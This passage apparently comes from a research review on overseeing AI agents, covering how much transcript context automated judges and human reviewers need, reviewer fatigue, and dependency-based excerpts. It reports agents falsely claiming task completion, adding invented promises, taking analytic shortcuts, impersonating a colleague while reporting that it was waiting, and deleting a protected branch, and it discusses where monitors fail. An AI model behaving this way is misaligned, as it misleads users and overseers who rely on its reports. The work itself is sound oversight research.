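| Five | 0.59 | 0.62 | 37% |
| All | 0.55 | 0.60 | 33% |

Felicia and colleagues conclude that five steps is the best length and that the full history dilutes the useful evidence. They may be right, but their support for this is weak, because the gap between five steps and the full history is about 23 of the test's 639 harmful runs, which could be chance.

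The runs were also synthetic and short. Language models wrote them, with 3 to 20 steps each and a harmful action at a chosen point. "All earlier steps" therefore meant at most 19, whereas the security-testing runs that Caldwell and colleagues used had a median of 38.5 calls and a maximum of 170. Results from runs this short can't show whether five steps would be enough in a run of several hundred.

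With a five-step window, the same judge had an early intervention rate of 0.59 on these runs but 0.89 on a smaller set built from incidents the researchers hadn't used before. Within the larger set, its rate fell from 0.71 on runs of 3 to 8 steps to 0.47 on runs of 15 to 20 steps. The judge never saw more than five earlier steps, so having too much to read can't explain the decline. Longer runs probably gave it more chances to raise a false alarm before the harm began.

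The researchers also asked three security engineers to go through 100 harmful runs step by step. The engineers' consensus had an early intervention rate of 0.92. But the researchers didn't vary how much the engineers saw, so the result doesn't show how context affects people. The sample also contained no harmless runs, so the result doesn't show how many false alarms people would raise.

Monitoring also differs from reviewing a flagged action, because a monitor has to notice when something goes wrong, while a reviewer has to decide whether a particular action was acceptable. The recent steps may be enough to see that an agent is copying a database, but the permission to copy it could be in the first message.

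*MCAIR* (Xu, Song and colleagues, 2026) tested how well two automated judges could detect when an agent's final report falsely claimed that it had completed its task. The judges always saw the user's instruction and the relevant files, along with either the final answer alone, the answer and the last 30% of the run, or the full run. Each judge assessed runs from three agents, which gave six comparisons between the last 30% and the full run. F1 was slightly higher with the last 30% in all six, by 0.001 to 0.041.

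The researchers suspect that old errors and abandoned drafts distracted the judges from the relevant evidence. That evidence also tends to come late for this question, because an agent often discovers shortly before writing the report that it can't finish a task. Neither study tested a window built from the entries an action depended on rather than the most recent ones.

### Judging from the final reply

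A reviewer has the least to read when shown only the user's request and the agent's final reply. *trajectory-judge* (Mohammadi, 2026) tested how much a judge misses with just those two messages. In its simulated customer-support desk, an agent has to look up an order, confirm that the customer is eligible and issue a refund. A script produced correct runs, and a program then inserted a single fault into copies of them. Each faulty run could therefore be compared with a correct one that differed only in the fault and its direct consequences.

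Four of the six types of fault left the final reply unchanged. For example, the agent might refund the right amount without checking eligibility, then send the customer the same message as in the clean run. A judge that saw only the request and reply flagged between 34% and 76% of these faults, depending on the type. It flagged the matching clean runs, where the text it saw was identical, just as often, so it was reacting to something in the replies unrelated to the faults.

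Mohammadi's remedy is to subtract one rate from the other:

$$\Delta = \text{share of faulty runs flagged} - \text{share of their clean twins flagged}$$

The judge that saw only the reply had a $\Delta$ of zero on all four types of fault. The same model, given every step and told to check each one, flagged all 200 of these faults and none of the 100 clean runs, so its $\Delta$ was 1. A smaller model's results are an even clearer example of how recall can mislead. It caught 99% of all the faults, but only because it flagged 397 of the 400 runs, including every clean one.

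The two main judges differed in their instructions as well as in what they saw, so Mohammadi ran a further test that varied these separately. A judge that saw only the reply couldn't detect the hidden faults, whatever its instructions. A judge that saw every step but was told to assess the reply reached a $\Delta$ of 0.69, compared with 1 for the judge told to check each step. The judge assessing the reply caught every refund that was the wrong amount or lacked an eligibility check, but it missed many less obvious faults, such as fetching the order a second time instead of the refund policy.

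Even when the judge checked every step, it often failed to check the agent's reply properly. In one type of fault, the agent followed the procedure correctly but added an invented promise to its reply. One run ended with a claim that the agent had cancelled a subscription, although no subscription appeared in the record. The judge went through all six steps and approved the run. Of the four versions of the invented promise, the judge caught one, an apology with a voucher, all eight times, but it caught the other three only once in 42 attempts in total.

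These were small models, and a program had inserted the faults, one per run. When Mohammadi let a model act as the support agent in 60 cases, a rule-based checker found problems in 13, and the step-checking judge flagged only six of those. The perfect score on inserted faults is therefore a poor guide to how well such a judge would catch an agent's own mistakes. The reply-only judge's score of zero applies more generally, because any judge will treat two identical records alike.

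### When a longer window can't help

Xu (2026), in *The Oversight Gap*, works out what follows when two cases produce the same record. Suppose a company's assistant serves many customers, and one asks for the delivery address on their account. The assistant replies with a plausible address, and nothing in the conversation shows whether it is that customer's or leaked from another customer's file.

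Xu measures performance by balanced accuracy, which is the average of the share of violations a judge blocks and the share of acceptable cases it approves. Guessing gives 50%. Let $P_0$ be the probability distribution of records in acceptable cases and $P_1$ the distribution in violations. If a judge approves the records in some set $A$ and blocks the rest, its balanced accuracy is

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\big[P_0(A) + 1 - P_1(A)\big] = \tfrac{1}{2} + \tfrac{1}{2}\big[P_0(A) - P_1(A)\big]$$

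The bracket on the right can't exceed the total variation distance between the two distributions, written $\text{TV}(P_0, P_1)$. This is the largest difference between the probabilities that they give to any one set of records. So for every judge,

$$\text{balanced accuracy} \le \tfrac{1}{2} + \tfrac{1}{2}\,\text{TV}(P_0, P_1)$$

The distance is 0 if acceptable cases and violations produce each record equally often, in which case no judge can do better than a coin toss. It is 1 if the two never produce the same record, which makes a perfect judge possible.

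The limit also applies to review windows. A narrow window shows only part of what a wider one shows, and removing information can't make the two kinds of case easier to tell apart. Widening the window therefore never lowers the best possible accuracy, but an actual judge can fall further below that maximum with a wider window, as Claude Sonnet 4.6 did.

Xu tested the zero-distance case with conversations of 2 to 64 turns, and the judges' average accuracy stayed between 49.6% and 50.3% at every length. Reading more of the transcript also won't reveal an approval given by phone if the approval left no trace there.

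Judges should mark a case as unverifiable when they can't decide it. When Xu gave models that option, they chose it in only 12.6% of the cases that were impossible to decide. Some models approved nearly everything, and others blocked most of it.

Even when a transcript contains the answer, its length can affect a judge's accuracy. In another test, Xu gave seven models a second run of the same request, with different data in the other customer's file, and a rule for comparing the two answers. If the answer changed, it had depended on the other customer's data. Two of the models lost up to 39 percentage points of accuracy as the conversations grew from 2 to 64 turns, while the other five held steady or improved. Their results on short conversations did not predict the drop, so an automated judge needs testing on transcripts as long as the ones it will handle.

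The judges also missed evidence they had been shown. In the easiest version of the leak test, the assistant gave a value of the wrong kind, such as a blood type instead of an address. A 20-line program caught every such leak, but nine language models averaged only 60.9% accuracy. Xu added an instruction to check whether the value was the right kind for the field. Among the seven models tested with and without it, average accuracy rose from 58.9% to 83.8%. The instruction made no difference when the records were identical.

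### From automated judges to people

Some of these results apply to human reviewers without further testing. The mathematical limit holds for any judge, however intelligent, so a person also can't detect a skipped eligibility check from a reply that doesn't mention it.

Seeing the user's request probably helps reviewers of flagged actions too, since crowd workers and automated judges both improved when they saw it. Both were too lenient without context, but none of these experiments told the judges that something had already raised an alarm. A reviewer of flagged actions knows this, and with too little context might condemn the action instead.

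The best window length for a model is weak evidence of the best length for a person. A model can process a long transcript in minutes, while a person would need hours and might start skimming. People's accuracy may therefore start to fall at shorter window lengths than the automated judges' did. But an experienced reviewer may be better at ignoring irrelevant steps. Individual automated judges sometimes responded in opposite ways to the same extra material, so anyone testing human reviewers should look at each person's results as well as the average.

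Xu's result with the added instruction supports the earlier suggestion to ask reviewers whether the user's words cover what the command would change. This question adds almost nothing to what they have to read. But a narrow question could make reviewers overlook other problems, as happened when Mohammadi's judge checked the steps and accepted the invented promises. If the agent's final message matters, the reviewer should get a separate question about it.

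None of these studies compared people's judgments of the same agent action when they saw different amounts of the transcript. Caldwell and colleagues have published their labelled calls, so somebody could run that experiment fairly cheaply. New testers would judge a sample of the calls, with one group seeing only the request and the call, another also seeing the earlier calls, and a third seeing the full history. Comparing each group's verdicts with the original testers' majority verdicts would show how much each addition improves accuracy. The third group is essential because its disagreements with the original testers can't come from missing context. A random sample of 500 calls would contain only about 39 violations, too few to measure precisely how often reviewers miss them, so the sample should include extra violations, and the false-alarm figures should be adjusted to account for them.

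## What human reviewers catch, and what workload does to them

People who check an agent's work miss many of its mistakes, and they are often confident in their wrong verdicts. In experiments, what they catch depends on how the record is laid out, how visible the mistake is and how many decisions they have already made.

### Checking a finished task

*Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports three studies from Microsoft of people checking Magentic-UI, an agent that operates a web browser. Each study had 12 participants, all employees of a large technology company.

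The researchers began with the agent's existing interface, which shows its plan, a description of every action, summaries and screenshots. Participants found this long and repetitive, and they missed small errors that changed the result. One task was to work out how much a family would save by buying annual passes to the Seattle Aquarium instead of day tickets. Ten of the 12 completed attempts gave a wrong answer. In six cases the agent couldn't find the child's price and estimated it. Only three participants noticed, and none of them found the right answer.

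The researchers then made three kinds of summary by hand. A flowchart showed the agent's main actions in order. A "citation" summary explained the answer in prose, with links to screenshots. A "specification" listed the answer's requirements, marked which ones the agent had met, and stated the agent's assumptions. Participants judged whether finished answers were correct and could always open the full record.

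| Summary | Accuracy on wrong answers | Accuracy on right answers | Average time per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flowchart | 39% | 92% | 6 min 31 s |
| Citation | 52% | 83% | 6 min 30 s |
| Specification | 65% | 100% | 8 min 45 s |

Each summary had its own three tasks, so some of these differences may come from how difficult the tasks were. The participants' explanations are more informative. When they accepted a wrong answer, they often wrote that the agent's process had looked reasonable. One wrote that the steps "seem logical, so I would believe it is correct".

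A sensible process is weak evidence because it looks much the same whether or not the agent carried out each step properly. For the aquarium, the agent had to look up both sets of prices, multiply and subtract, and that outline would be the same if the agent had guessed one of the prices. Likewise, an outline of the branch deletion wouldn't show whether the agent's pattern also matched unmerged branches.

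Reviewers who don't see an agent's process can also miss a faulty method. *The Oversight Fallacy* (Passi and Singh, 2026) describes a biology laboratory that asked an agent to compare how fast fruit flies moved with a light on and off. The agent should have averaged each fly's speed and then averaged across the group, but it used one fly to represent them all. That fly happened to move at close to the average speed, so the answer fell within the permitted margin and passed. The scientists discovered the shortcut only when they went through the agent's steps. A reviewer therefore needs to see what the decisive steps did and returned, which neither an outline nor a final answer shows.

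For their last study, Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues combined the specification with the full record, so clicking a requirement brought up the relevant text and screenshot. Twelve new participants each judged eight answers, four with the old interface and four with the new one. Half the answers were wrong.

The researchers report the differences as Hedges' $g$, which expresses a gap between two averages in standard deviations:

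$$g = J \times \frac{\bar{x}_{\text{new}} - \bar{x}_{\text{old}}}{s}$$

Here $s$ is the standard deviation and $J$ is a small-sample correction slightly below 1. By convention, an effect of 0.2 is small, 0.5 is medium and 0.8 is large.

When participants correctly identified a wrong answer, they took 230 seconds with the new interface and 271 with the old one ($g$ = −0.65). Across all tasks, they saved only 12 seconds on average ($g$ = −0.29). Accuracy rose from 72.9% to 77.1% ($g$ = 0.18), or two more correct judgments out of 48. Judging by the published averages, both came from right answers that participants no longer rejected. Participants missed 11 of the 24 wrong answers with each interface.

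However, their average confidence about those misses rose from 3.64 to 4.82 on a seven-point scale, an effect size of $g = 0.85$. The 95% confidence interval runs from 0.01 to 1.88, so the true effect could be tiny or very large.

The ticks may have contributed. The researchers based them on the agent's own record, so a requirement that the agent had wrongly recorded as met still got a green tick. Participants could easily have taken the tick for an independent check. A checklist for reviewers should tick an item only if a tool output supports it, and link to that output.

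### Defects that pass the tests

In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) tested how much people depend on a visible sign of failure. They asked 36 people who knew some Python to complete six short programming tasks with a coding agent. For each person, the agent wrote correct code on two tasks, code with a silent defect on two, and code that visibly failed on two.

A visible failure made the automatic checks fail, with a comment pointing out the problem. Participants couldn't move on until the checks passed, so the researchers don't give a comparable detection rate for these failures. Code with a silent defect passed the checks. In one billing task, for example, it ignored refunds instead of subtracting them. The instructions had warned that the checks covered only basic functions.

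Participants found and fixed 28 of 71 silent defects, or 39%. They missed the other 43, and in 34 of those cases (79%) they rated their confidence at 4 or 5 out of 5. They were almost as confident when they missed a defect as when they fixed one. The share of participants who caught the defect ranged from 8% to 75% across tasks, while average confidence stayed between 3.8 and 4.5. A reviewer's confidence is therefore a poor guide to which verdicts need a second look.

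Few of the misses came from doing nothing. In 65 of the 71 cases, the participant did more than run the required checks, but much of this extra work couldn't have exposed the defect:

| Stage reached | Cases out of 71 |
|---|---|
| Did some extra checking | 65 |
| Checked something specific to the task's requirements | 40 |
| Produced evidence that could expose the defect | 35 |
| Recognised the defect | 30 |
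| Fixed it | 26 |

Participants fixed two more defects without such targeted checks. The largest loss came early, when people reran the example they had been given or asked the agent to check its own code. Similarly, *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (Dhanorkar, 2026) found that some professional developers treat passing tests as a guarantee that the code is correct.

In five cases, participants produced output that exposed the defect but did not understand what it meant. Adding the decisive tool output to a review window may therefore not be enough. In the billing task, a reviewer would also need to know that a charge and an equal refund should add up to zero.

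Participants spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they resolved the defect and 5.8 minutes on those where they didn't. This doesn't prove that more time leads to better detection, because repairing a defect also takes time. The six beginners resolved 17% of the defects and the seven advanced programmers resolved 57%, while experience with AI agents made no measurable difference. These groups are small, but the results suggest choosing reviewers for their knowledge of the work rather than their familiarity with agents.

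### Watching an agent on manipulative websites

In *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents*, Tang, Chen and colleagues (2025) studied how people supervise an agent while it works. They built 16 websites, each with one manipulative design, such as a pre-ticked box agreeing to share personal data. Each of the 22 participants did eight tasks alone. For the other eight, they watched a recording of Operator, OpenAI's browser agent, and could pause or abandon it.

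Supervised runs avoided the manipulation more often than people working alone on ten of the designs, equally often on four, and less often on two. With the pre-ticked box, the avoidance rate rose from 33% to 80%. Only about 11 people faced each design in each condition, so these percentages are rough.

The agent may account for much of the avoidance seen under supervision. When Tang and colleagues tested Operator by itself, it avoided 11 of the designs and stopped to ask for confirmation on the other five. Those five, where the agent left the decision to a person, also had the lowest avoidance rates under supervision, between 25% and 82%, compared with at least 90% for the rest.

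Participants also noticed less manipulation when they supervised the agent, reporting none in 66% of those tasks compared with 59% of the tasks they did alone. Tang and colleagues attribute this to attentional tunnelling, in which people looked at whatever the agent had selected and ignored the rest of the page. Some participants never saw the other products, or the tabs the agent hadn't opened. The display showed what the agent was doing but not why, and 13 of the 22 participants said they had to guess its reasons.

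Reading a transcript could narrow a reviewer's attention in the same way, because it records only what the agent did. If the agent never ran the command that would have shown which branches were merged, no entry in the transcript points to the omission, and the reviewer has to think of the missing check without a prompt.

### Approving one command at a time

People approving commands have less to read than any of these participants, but they make far more decisions. Anthropic published the largest test of this in August 2026. It hired 1,053 testers who knew only that they were taking part in a coding study. Partway through each session, the software replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command, which never ran.

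Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused the dangerous command. Anthropic's automated judge blocked 89% of the same commands. Testers refused about 17% of the dangerous commands that appeared early in a session and about 5% of those that came after 50 or more prompts.

There are several reasons not to take 13.6% as the normal detection rate for human reviewers. The testers worked in a test environment with none of their own files at risk, so they had less reason to be careful than a developer at work. Anthropic was also comparing its own product with the manual approvals it was about to replace as the default. Anthropic doesn't report false alarms from the same test, so the comparison is incomplete.

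The drop from 17% to 5% also compares different people, because each tester saw only one dangerous command. Those who had already answered 50 prompts may have clicked fastest from the start. Fatigue is a plausible explanation, but the published figures can't separate it from differences between testers.

Most importantly for choosing a review window, Anthropic didn't vary how much context the testers saw. The result shows that people often approve dangerous commands that appear in routine permission prompts, but not how many they would have caught if they had seen the user's request and the earlier steps.

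In ordinary use, people approve 97% of Claude Code's permission prompts but reject 39% of the plans it presents. Most commands are probably harmless, so approving nearly all of them isn't necessarily a mistake, and users may reject a plan because they want something done differently rather than because they have found a danger. Even so, the gap suggests that people engage more with a description of the intended work than with a single command.

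Permission prompts often give reviewers little information. According to *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026), most prompts in commercial products show only a raw command on one line. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents mishandling files and found that problems with user review contributed to 105. In 80 of those, the user had turned on automatic approval, and in 31, the prompt didn't make clear what the command would do to the files (a few reports involved both problems). For example, a request to run a script called "setup.py" looks routine, but approving it permits whatever the script contains.

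Software practitioners interviewed for *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) said they became less careful over time and sometimes skipped review when they were in a hurry. A long series of approvals may therefore reflect tiredness or a deadline rather than growing trust, which makes earlier approvals a poor guide to what a user has authorised.

Reviewing an agent's code carefully doesn't seem to stop developers from approving its actions without close review. Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026), in *From Delegation to Action Approval*, surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents. Among those who carefully reviewed most or all of the agent's code, 61% said they often approved at least one type of action without close review, compared with 67% of everyone else, which is not a reliable difference. Developers who knew of a security or privacy problem involving agents were more likely to approve actions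 this way than those who didn't (70% against 43%). People who use agents heavily may both hear of more incidents and approve more prompts, but that gap remained after Wu and colleagues adjusted for how much people used agents. The developers reported their own habits in all of these results.

People do better in some settings. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) asked 113 people who didn't work in software to supervise a simulated assistant through a day of 18 actions. Seven of the actions went beyond what the user had asked for, such as posting publicly that the user was travelling. Participants who had to approve every action blocked 60% of these oversteps.

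That is more than four times the rate in Anthropic's test, and the oversteps were far more common, at seven in 18. Rarity may explain only part of the gap, because the prompts were also in plain language and the actions were milder. Some approvals may not have been errors. Of the participants who approved every action themselves, 88% let the assistant call the airport to confirm a flight, which nobody had asked it to do but many people would welcome.

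Removing routine prompts didn't make Yan's participants stricter. In another group, a model automatically approved eight harmless actions and sent the other ten to participants, including all seven oversteps. People still approved 46% of the oversteps, even though seven of the ten prompts they saw were oversteps. A session of 18 actions was probably too short to tire anyone, so there was little fatigue to relieve. But the result does show that a good flag can't replace an explanation of what is wrong with the action.

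### Rare violations in a queue of flags

Real violations are usually much rarer than in Yan's study. Suppose agents take 10,000 actions, of which 10 are harmful. A program flags 90% of the harmful actions and 1% of the harmless ones. It therefore produces 9 correct flags and about 100 false alarms, and the share of flags that are real is

$$\frac{10 \times 0.90}{10 \times 0.90 + 9{,}990 \times 0.01} = \frac{9}{108.9} \approx 8\%$$

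The reviewer receives about 109 flags, and only one in 12 is a real violation, even though the flagger classifies 99% of all actions correctly.

Lowering the false-alarm rate therefore changes the queue more than raising recall does. At the rates Anthropic measured for its fast filter alone, 10,000 actions like these would produce about 860 flags, of which about nine would be real violations. At the rates for its full two-stage judge, the same actions would produce about 48 flags, of which about eight would be real. Adding the second stage misses one more violation but removes more than 800 false alarms from the reviewer's queue.

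A reviewer who works through a queue like this may start to expect every flag to be false. Psychologists have studied a similar problem in visual search, where people look for a target such as a weapon in an X-ray image. Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner showed in 2005 that people miss more targets when targets are rare, which is called the low-prevalence effect. Godwin, Menneer and colleagues (2015) note in *Understanding the contribution of target repetition and target expectation* that people also decide more quickly that nothing is there.

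Untrained people can miss 40% or more of targets that appear in at most 10% of images, according to *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance*. Caruso, Fox and colleagues (2026) point out in *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* that targets appear in well under 1% of cases in cancer screening and airport baggage checks.

Later experiments have reproduced the effect and begun to explain it. *Graded prioritisation of targets in search* reports that people searching for several kinds of target at once missed the rarer kinds more often and took longer to respond to them. In *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026) tested 60 people, comparing searches with targets in 10% and 50% of trials. They concluded that people miss rare targets mainly because their attention drifts.

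Nine of the 109 flags in the queue, or about 8%, are real cases, which is within the range where people missed 40% of targets. If reviewers missed 40% of the nine, they would catch between five and six, so the flagger and the reviewers together would stop little more than half of the original ten. If reviewers also judged 5% of the false alarms guilty, about half of their guilty verdicts would be wrong.

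These figures are only an illustration, because judging an agent's action differs from spotting a shape. The reviewer already knows from the flag where to look, and reaches a verdict by reasoning about permission and consequences. But the reviewer still has to search the window for the message or output that decides the case, and may give up sooner if the last 11 flags were false.

Dissanayake and colleagues found a hint of this with coding agents. Participants resolved 12 of 24 silent defects that came immediately after a visible failure, but only one of 11 when the agent had completed one task correctly in between. The second group had only six people, so the result is tentative, but it suggests that a single success can make people relax.

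Some obvious remedies for missing rare targets in visual search have failed. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* describes seven that Wolfe and colleagues tried, including having two people search together and forcing people to respond more slowly. Only one increased detection. It gave people occasional bursts of trials in which targets were common and told them whether they had been right, but it also increased false alarms.

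Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026) tested a related method in *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*. They scattered known targets through the search and told people afterwards whether they had answered correctly. This reduced misses, but when there were two kinds of target, people improved most on the kind that appeared more often among the known targets. A team reviewing agents could likewise add old, settled violations to the queue and tell reviewers whether they judged them correctly. It would need to include many kinds of violation, since practice on cases of deleted files may not help reviewers notice leaked data.

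### A simulated reviewer who tires

If reviewers get worse as their workload grows, sending them more actions could let more harm through. Turan (2026) explores this possibility in *Oversight Has a Capacity*, using a simulation rather than real reviewers. In the model, the chance that a reviewer correctly stops a dangerous action after $\ell$ reviews is

$$r(\ell) = \max\big(0.2,\; 1 - 0.02 \times \max(0,\, \ell - C)\big)$$

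where $C$ is the reviewer's capacity. The reviewer makes no errors for the first $C$ reviews, then loses two percentage points with each further one, down to a minimum of 20%. With a capacity of 25, reliability is 50% after 50 reviews and reaches the minimum after 65.

Turan applied this to 125 actions that a language model or a set of rules had scored for risk. Actions that scored above a threshold went to the simulated reviewer, and the rest ran automatically. Sending the reviewer too few actions lets dangerous ones run unreviewed, but sending too many tires the reviewer.

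| Reviewer's capacity | Safest share of actions to send | Dangerous actions let through at that share | Let through if the reviewer sees everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 64% | 56% | 69% |
| 25 | 64% | 42% | 57% |
| 50 | 72% | 22% | 39% |

At every level of reviewer capacity, fewer dangerous actions got through when the reviewer saw only the riskier actions. Turan also simulated an attacker who hides one malicious action among 50 harmless ones. When the system sent 88% of routine actions for review, the tired reviewer approved the malicious action 40% of the time. When it sent 26%, the reviewer still had the capacity to catch it.

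As Turan acknowledges, this pattern follows from the assumption that reviewers tire, and nobody has fitted the curve to real people. The curve's starting point is generous, since Anthropic's testers missed most dangerous commands even early in a session. The percentages also depend on an unusual set of actions, two thirds of which Turan had labelled dangerous. If only one action in a thousand were harmful, the safest share to send to reviewers would be very different. The model is useful mainly because it makes the question measurable. A team could record how often its reviewers catch known violations after 10, 50 and 100 cases, and replace the assumed curve with its own.

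### Time per case and number of cases

Careful checking takes longer than most review queues allow. Passi and Singh describe a run in which five cooperating agents exchanged 90 messages, or 7,230 words, to answer one simple question about American presidents' birthplaces. Reading those messages would take about half an hour. In *Counsel* (2026), reviewers who checked flagged errors in agents' transcripts took about 20 minutes per run for customer-service tasks and 30 for data analysis.

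Checking every claim takes far longer. For *Why Your Deep Research Agent Fails?* (2026), two specialists each reviewed 20 research runs, averaging about 155 actions and 286 claims per run. Each specialist took between 25 and 50 hours in total, or up to two and a half hours per run. They agreed closely, with a kappa of 0.83, so checking this thoroughly can produce consistent judgments, but few teams could spend that long on every flag.

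A reviewer who had to clear all 109 flags in an eight-hour day would have under four and a half minutes for each. In Wu and colleagues' survey of developers, 69% agreed that line-by-line review can't keep up with the code agents produce, and 63% rated at least half of the ten listed supervision activities as very or extremely demanding.

Time spent on one case is therefore time taken from another. Let $H$ be the reviewer's available hours, $t$ the time per case, $\pi$ the share of flags that are real violations and $q(t)$ the chance of catching one when the reviewer spends time $t$ on it. If the queue is longer than the reviewer can finish, the number of violations caught is

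$$\pi \times \frac{H}{t} \times q(t)$$

Suppose a reviewer spends four minutes on each flag and catches 60% of the real violations among the flags they read. In eight hours they can judge 120 flags. If a longer transcript excerpt takes five minutes to review, they can judge only 96, and would have to catch 75% of the violations in those flags to catch as many as before. If the extra material raises the rate only to 70%, each verdict is more reliable but more violations get through, because 24 flags go unread.

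The formula leaves out fatigue. Shorter windows let the reviewer judge more cases, but the later ones may get less attention, as Turan assumes and Anthropic's figures suggest. Longer windows mean fewer decisions but more reading, which can also tire people. The formula also counts only violations caught, but a longer window may be worth the extra reading if it prevents enough false alarms.

An extra minute spent reading ten more routine steps may not improve the verdict, while a single message from the user takes seconds to read and can reverse it. When the reviewer can finish the queue without rushing, a longer excerpt no longer leaves other flags unread, so it is worth adding anything that makes the verdict more accurate, until the amount of reading starts to tire the reviewer.

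## Building the excerpt from what the action depended on

A review window can contain the last few steps before the flagged action or the entries the action depended on, wherever they are in the transcript. Recent steps are easier to collect, and StepShield's judge did slightly better with five of them than with the whole run. But an agent can read a file at step 12 and act on it at step 300, and a window of only recent steps would leave out the step where it read the file.

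Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, studied 95 failed runs by teams of agents. In the 88 runs where they measured the gap in messages, the first error came a median of 5.5 messages before the failure became visible, so a window of the last five messages would miss the error about half the time. Among the longer runs the median was 18 messages, and the largest gap was 126. A language model located the errors, and in 59% of the 88 runs its choice was within one message of the mistake that human annotators had called decisive.

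They also describe an agent in a simulated software company that had to ask a colleague, Alex Turner, where to find some code. The agent renamed its chat account "Alex Turner", sent the question to somebody else, and reported for the next 81 turns that it was waiting for a reply. To a reviewer who reads only the last five steps, the agent appears to be waiting for a slow colleague.

### Program slicing

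Selecting by dependency began as a debugging method. When a program prints a wrong number, the programmer wants to read only the lines that could have affected it. In 1981 Weiser, in *Program Slicing*, called those lines a slice and described how to find them automatically. Here is a small example:

```
1  read price, quantity
2  total = price * quantity
3  visits = visits + 1
4  if total > 100: total = total - 10
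5  print total
```

The search works backwards from a line and the variables that matter there, in this case `total` at line 5. It keeps each line that could change one of those variables, and adds whatever that line used to the list of variables to trace. It also keeps any condition that decides whether a kept line runs. The resulting slice contains lines 1, 2 and 4, plus the print statement, and leaves out the visit counter.

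Weiser found that experienced programmers already worked this way. He asked 21 of them to debug three short programs each, then showed them fragments of code and asked which ones they had seen. They recognised the relevant slice in almost half of the 63 cases, about as often as they recognised blocks of neighbouring lines, even though the slice's lines were scattered through the program.

Slices can save a lot of reading. They averaged 100 lines in a 380-line program and 20 lines in a 60-line program. No algorithm can always find the smallest possible slice, so practical tools keep some lines that don't matter. A review window should also err on the side of including too much.

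Weiser's slices cover every way a program might run. Korel and Laski (1988), in *Dynamic Program Slicing*, defined a slice for a single run, which is closer to what a transcript records. If the total was 80 in that run, line 4 changed nothing and the slice can leave it out.

### Tracing a break-in backwards

Security analysts search backwards in the same way after a break-in. They start from something suspicious, such as an altered system file, and use the operating system's log to find the program that wrote it. Then they look for what started that program and what it had read. Repeating this can lead to the point of entry, such as a web server that unexpectedly opened a command shell.

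Timestamps in the log rule out many false leads. If a program changed a file at noon, nothing it read at one o'clock can have affected that change. The same rule helps when agents work in parallel on shared files, because a file may have changed again after the agent under review read it.

A chronological log doesn't directly show how its entries are connected. *From Agent Traces to Trust* (2026), a survey of ways to trace evidence through agents' runs, recommends turning the log into a graph whose links show when one entry used, supported or contradicted another.

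### The algorithm

For a flagged action, the search has five stages:

1. List what the action used, including files, credentials, targets and permissions.
2. Search backwards for the steps that produced or changed each of these.
3. List what those steps used, and repeat to a set depth.
4. Add every user message that grants or limits authority.
5. Add the state of the target before and after the action.

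*Success Leaves Detours* (2026) gives an exact rule for the backward search. Its purpose is to trim an agent's successful run into a short set of instructions for later use. Let $R$ be the set of facts that still need a source. The program goes through the run from the end and keeps step $t$ if the step's effects, $\text{Eff}_t$, include anything in $R$. It then updates the set:

$$R \leftarrow (R \setminus \text{Eff}_t) \cup \text{Pre}(a_t)$$

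Here $\text{Pre}(a_t)$ is whatever the step's action needed to work. In the paper's example, the search starts from an open gate and keeps the steps in which the agent unlocked the gate, walked to it, took the code, searched a desk and asked a technician. It drops the detours.

This rule removes a fact from $R$ as soon as the search finds the latest step that produced it. That is fine for a set of instructions, but an agent may build up a file over several steps, and a reviewer may need to see all of them. For review, the file should stay in $R$ until the search reaches the step that created it.

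The rule also finds only what the action used. If the user forbade the deletion and the agent ignored the message, tracing back from the deletion will not find the message. Stage 4 therefore collects the user's messages separately.

Anything left in $R$ when the search reaches the start of the transcript has no source in the transcript. It may have existed before the session, or the agent may have invented it. Any such item should be marked in the window.

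Like other information about the outcome, the state after the action should normally come after the reviewer's first verdict.

### The branch deletion in ten steps

Here is a longer invented version of the branch deletion. The five-step window contains the five steps before the deletion and any messages sent between those steps.

| Entry | What happened | Five-step window | Dependency window |
|---|---|---|---|
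| Message | The user writes, "Fix the login test and list the old branches on the server. Leave Priya's alone." | | Yes |
| Step 1 | The agent runs the login test, which fails. | | |
| Step 2 | It reads the project settings, which contain the server's address and a key that permits deletions. | | Yes |
| Step 3 | It lists 43 branches on the server with their authors and dates. Priya changed "old-search" yesterday. | | Yes |
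| Step 4 | It writes the 12 branch names that begin with "old-" to a file, prune.txt. | | Yes |
| Step 5 | It edits the login code. | Yes | |
| Step 6 | It runs the test again, which passes. | Yes | |
| Step 7 | It corrects a spelling mistake in the documentation. | Yes | |
| Message | The user writes, "Great. Clean up old branches." | Yes | Yes |
| Step 8 | It opens the test report. | Yes | |
| Step 9 | It checks the free space on the user's laptop. | Yes | |
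| Step 10 | It deletes every branch named in prune.txt from the server. | Yes | Yes |

A reviewer with the five-step window sees a request to clean up old branches, followed by a command that does so. The window doesn't show which branches prune.txt lists, so the reviewer could easily judge the deletion acceptable.

The dependency search starts from step 10, which used prune.txt, the server's address and the key. Step 4 wrote the file, and step 2 supplied the address and key. Step 4 in turn depended on the listing from step 3, which also used the address and key. The search ends there, and the program adds both user messages to the excerpt. It also records that the server had 43 branches before the deletion and 31 afterwards, with "old-search" among those missing.

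The reviewer can now see that the user had protected Priya's branches, that she was the author of one in the listing, and that the agent deleted it anyway. That deletion was unauthorised. If the listing shows that nobody had touched the other 11 branches for a year, the request covered them.

Stopping after one round would have left out step 3, so the reviewer would have known that "old-search" was in the file but not that the agent had seen whose branch it was. Even with two rounds, the dependency window has four steps and two messages, while the window of recent steps has six steps and one message.

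### Links between demands, actions and responses

*What Did the Agent Actually Do?* (Sun, Yan et al., 2026) tests whether linking related entries helps automated judges. One part of its benchmark, AgentMonBench, uses 100 real programming sessions in which the user objected to something the agent had decided. In one session, the agent's cleanup risked deleting saved data the user wanted to keep. The researchers cut each session just before the objection and asked a model to identify the decision the user most needed to check and to cite one or two entries as evidence. An entry was a paragraph of the agent's prose or a tool call with its output.

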